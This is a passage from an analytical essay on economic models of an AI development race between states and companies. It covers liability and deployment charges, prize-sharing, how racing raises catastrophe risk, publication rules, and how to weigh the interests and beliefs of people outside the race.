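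His remedies work less well when the rivals disagree, because each state responds to them according to its own belief about the risk. With a liability of 20, A would hold back until V reached 8.71. B, knowing that A would wait, would deploy once V passed 1.68. Delaying B until 8.71 would take a liability of about 154, since B thinks it will probably never have to pay. A charge of 7.7 for deploying, whether or not harm followed, would have the same effect (own calculation). When the bolder state dismisses the danger, charging for deployment without a safety certificate therefore works better than charging for harm, provided that the certifier doesn't share B's belief.

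Prize-sharing has a similar limit, because it removes B's fear of losing without changing B's opinion of the technology. If the follower received 49 per cent of the prize, B would no longer need to hurry, but it would still expect a gain from deploying alone once V passed 1.24 (own calculation).

### What makes racers go too fast?

Gan divides the distortion into parts. His measure is the hurdle described earlier, the cut in total hazard that would persuade a company to accept another month of delay. For a racing company it is

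Nr + κ(N − 1)z,

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and z is the prize's share of what is at stake (π in Gan's notation). A common rule for all companies would have a hurdle of only r. With three companies, the racing hurdle of 8.3 per cent a month consists of 0.25 for impatience, 0.50 because each company counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and 7.5 for the contest over the prize.

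The last figure depends on Gan's assumption that racing companies spend half their computing power on research. Gan sets κ to whatever value produces that result, so the contest accounts for everything that the other two parts can't explain.

He also estimates how much of the extra risk each distortion causes. The risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent under racing and about 6 per cent under a common rule. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the risk would fall to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap. If each company counted all the hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33 per cent. Removing the contest would then close the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two distortions reinforce each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the hazard it creates responds three times as strongly to any reward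 for speed.

| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | Contest removed first | Contest removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

The rows show the contest's share of the gap. People who disagreed about the danger would therefore also disagree about its main cause. At 75 per cent the contest matters more on average, which favours making the prize depend less on speed, whereas at 25 per cent the neglected hazard matters more, which favours holding companies responsible for the harm they cause.

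They could still agree on much of the remedy. The best common rule puts 0.06 per cent of computing power into research if the higher risk estimate is right and 0.72 per cent if the lower one is, compared with 50 per cent in the race. Slowing to 0.72 per cent would be an improvement in both versions of the model (own inference from Gan's results), so they would disagree only about whether to cut further, to 0.06 per cent. But the model can't reproduce the assumed race if the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, so this agreement might not extend to someone like B.

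A common rule could require companies to publish their discoveries immediately instead of limiting their speed. Gan finds that all would then slow to the best common pace, because nobody could get ahead and each would bear the full hazard from its own work. He acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could read whatever they published. Restraint by one company would achieve much less. If only one slowed to the best common pace, the others would cut research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the risk would still be 57 per cent.

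### The people outside the race

Both benchmarks leave most people out. Tan's planner counts only the two racing states, and Gan's common rule maximises the companies' joint payoff without counting losses to anyone else. Even within a racing state, what the government prefers may not be good for its citizens. Mongin draws a similar distinction between preference and welfare, using the example of a smoker who prefers to smoke but would be better off stopping.

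Counting outsiders can settle a dispute that the rivals' own payoffs leave open. With the joint gain of 4, the rivals' expected net gain from the race is 2.8 by B's risk estimate of 0.05. If everyone else would lose more than 56 in total in a catastrophe, the race would be a mistake even by that estimate. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's population, so if harm were proportional to population, everyone else would lose about 75. However, this comparison assumes that outsiders gain nothing if AI is safe. If their gains were proportional to population too, the break-even risk would still be one in six (own calculation), and the rivals' estimates would again fall on opposite sides of it. How the benefits are shared therefore affects whether the race is worth its risk, as well as whether it is fair.

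Deciding whose beliefs should count on the outsiders' behalf is harder. Gilboa and colleagues consider the argument that people should be free to act on their own beliefs, however odd, just as they are on their own tastes. They don't accept it, and they find it even less convincing for a pension fund or bank that invests other people's money. They imagine a regulator asking such institutions to name one shared belief under which every party to a deal would gain. A government in an AI race resembles the pension fund in relation to its own citizens, but it has a weaker claim to risk the lives of foreigners, who never entrusted it with anything.

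If the two governments had to meet the regulator's demand for everyone exposed to the danger, their confidence in winning would matter little, because most outsiders would face the same catastrophe whoever won. If outsiders gained nothing from AI, no belief about the risk could justify the race to them. If they stood to gain 1 from AI and lose 10 in a catastrophe, an estimated risk below 1/11 could justify it (own calculation). B's estimate is low enough, but the no-betting test would also require the outsiders to prefer the race by their own beliefs, so any one of them could veto it.

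No government could obtain that consent from billions of people, and children and future generations have no beliefs about the risk to consult, so somebody has to choose an estimate for them. B's estimate is a poor choice if it rests only on a hunch that helps B justify a race it wants to win. A's is no better if A exaggerates the danger to slow a rival. An estimate from people with no stake in who wins would be easier to defend, but they might also disagree, which would leave the judge with a range instead of a single number.
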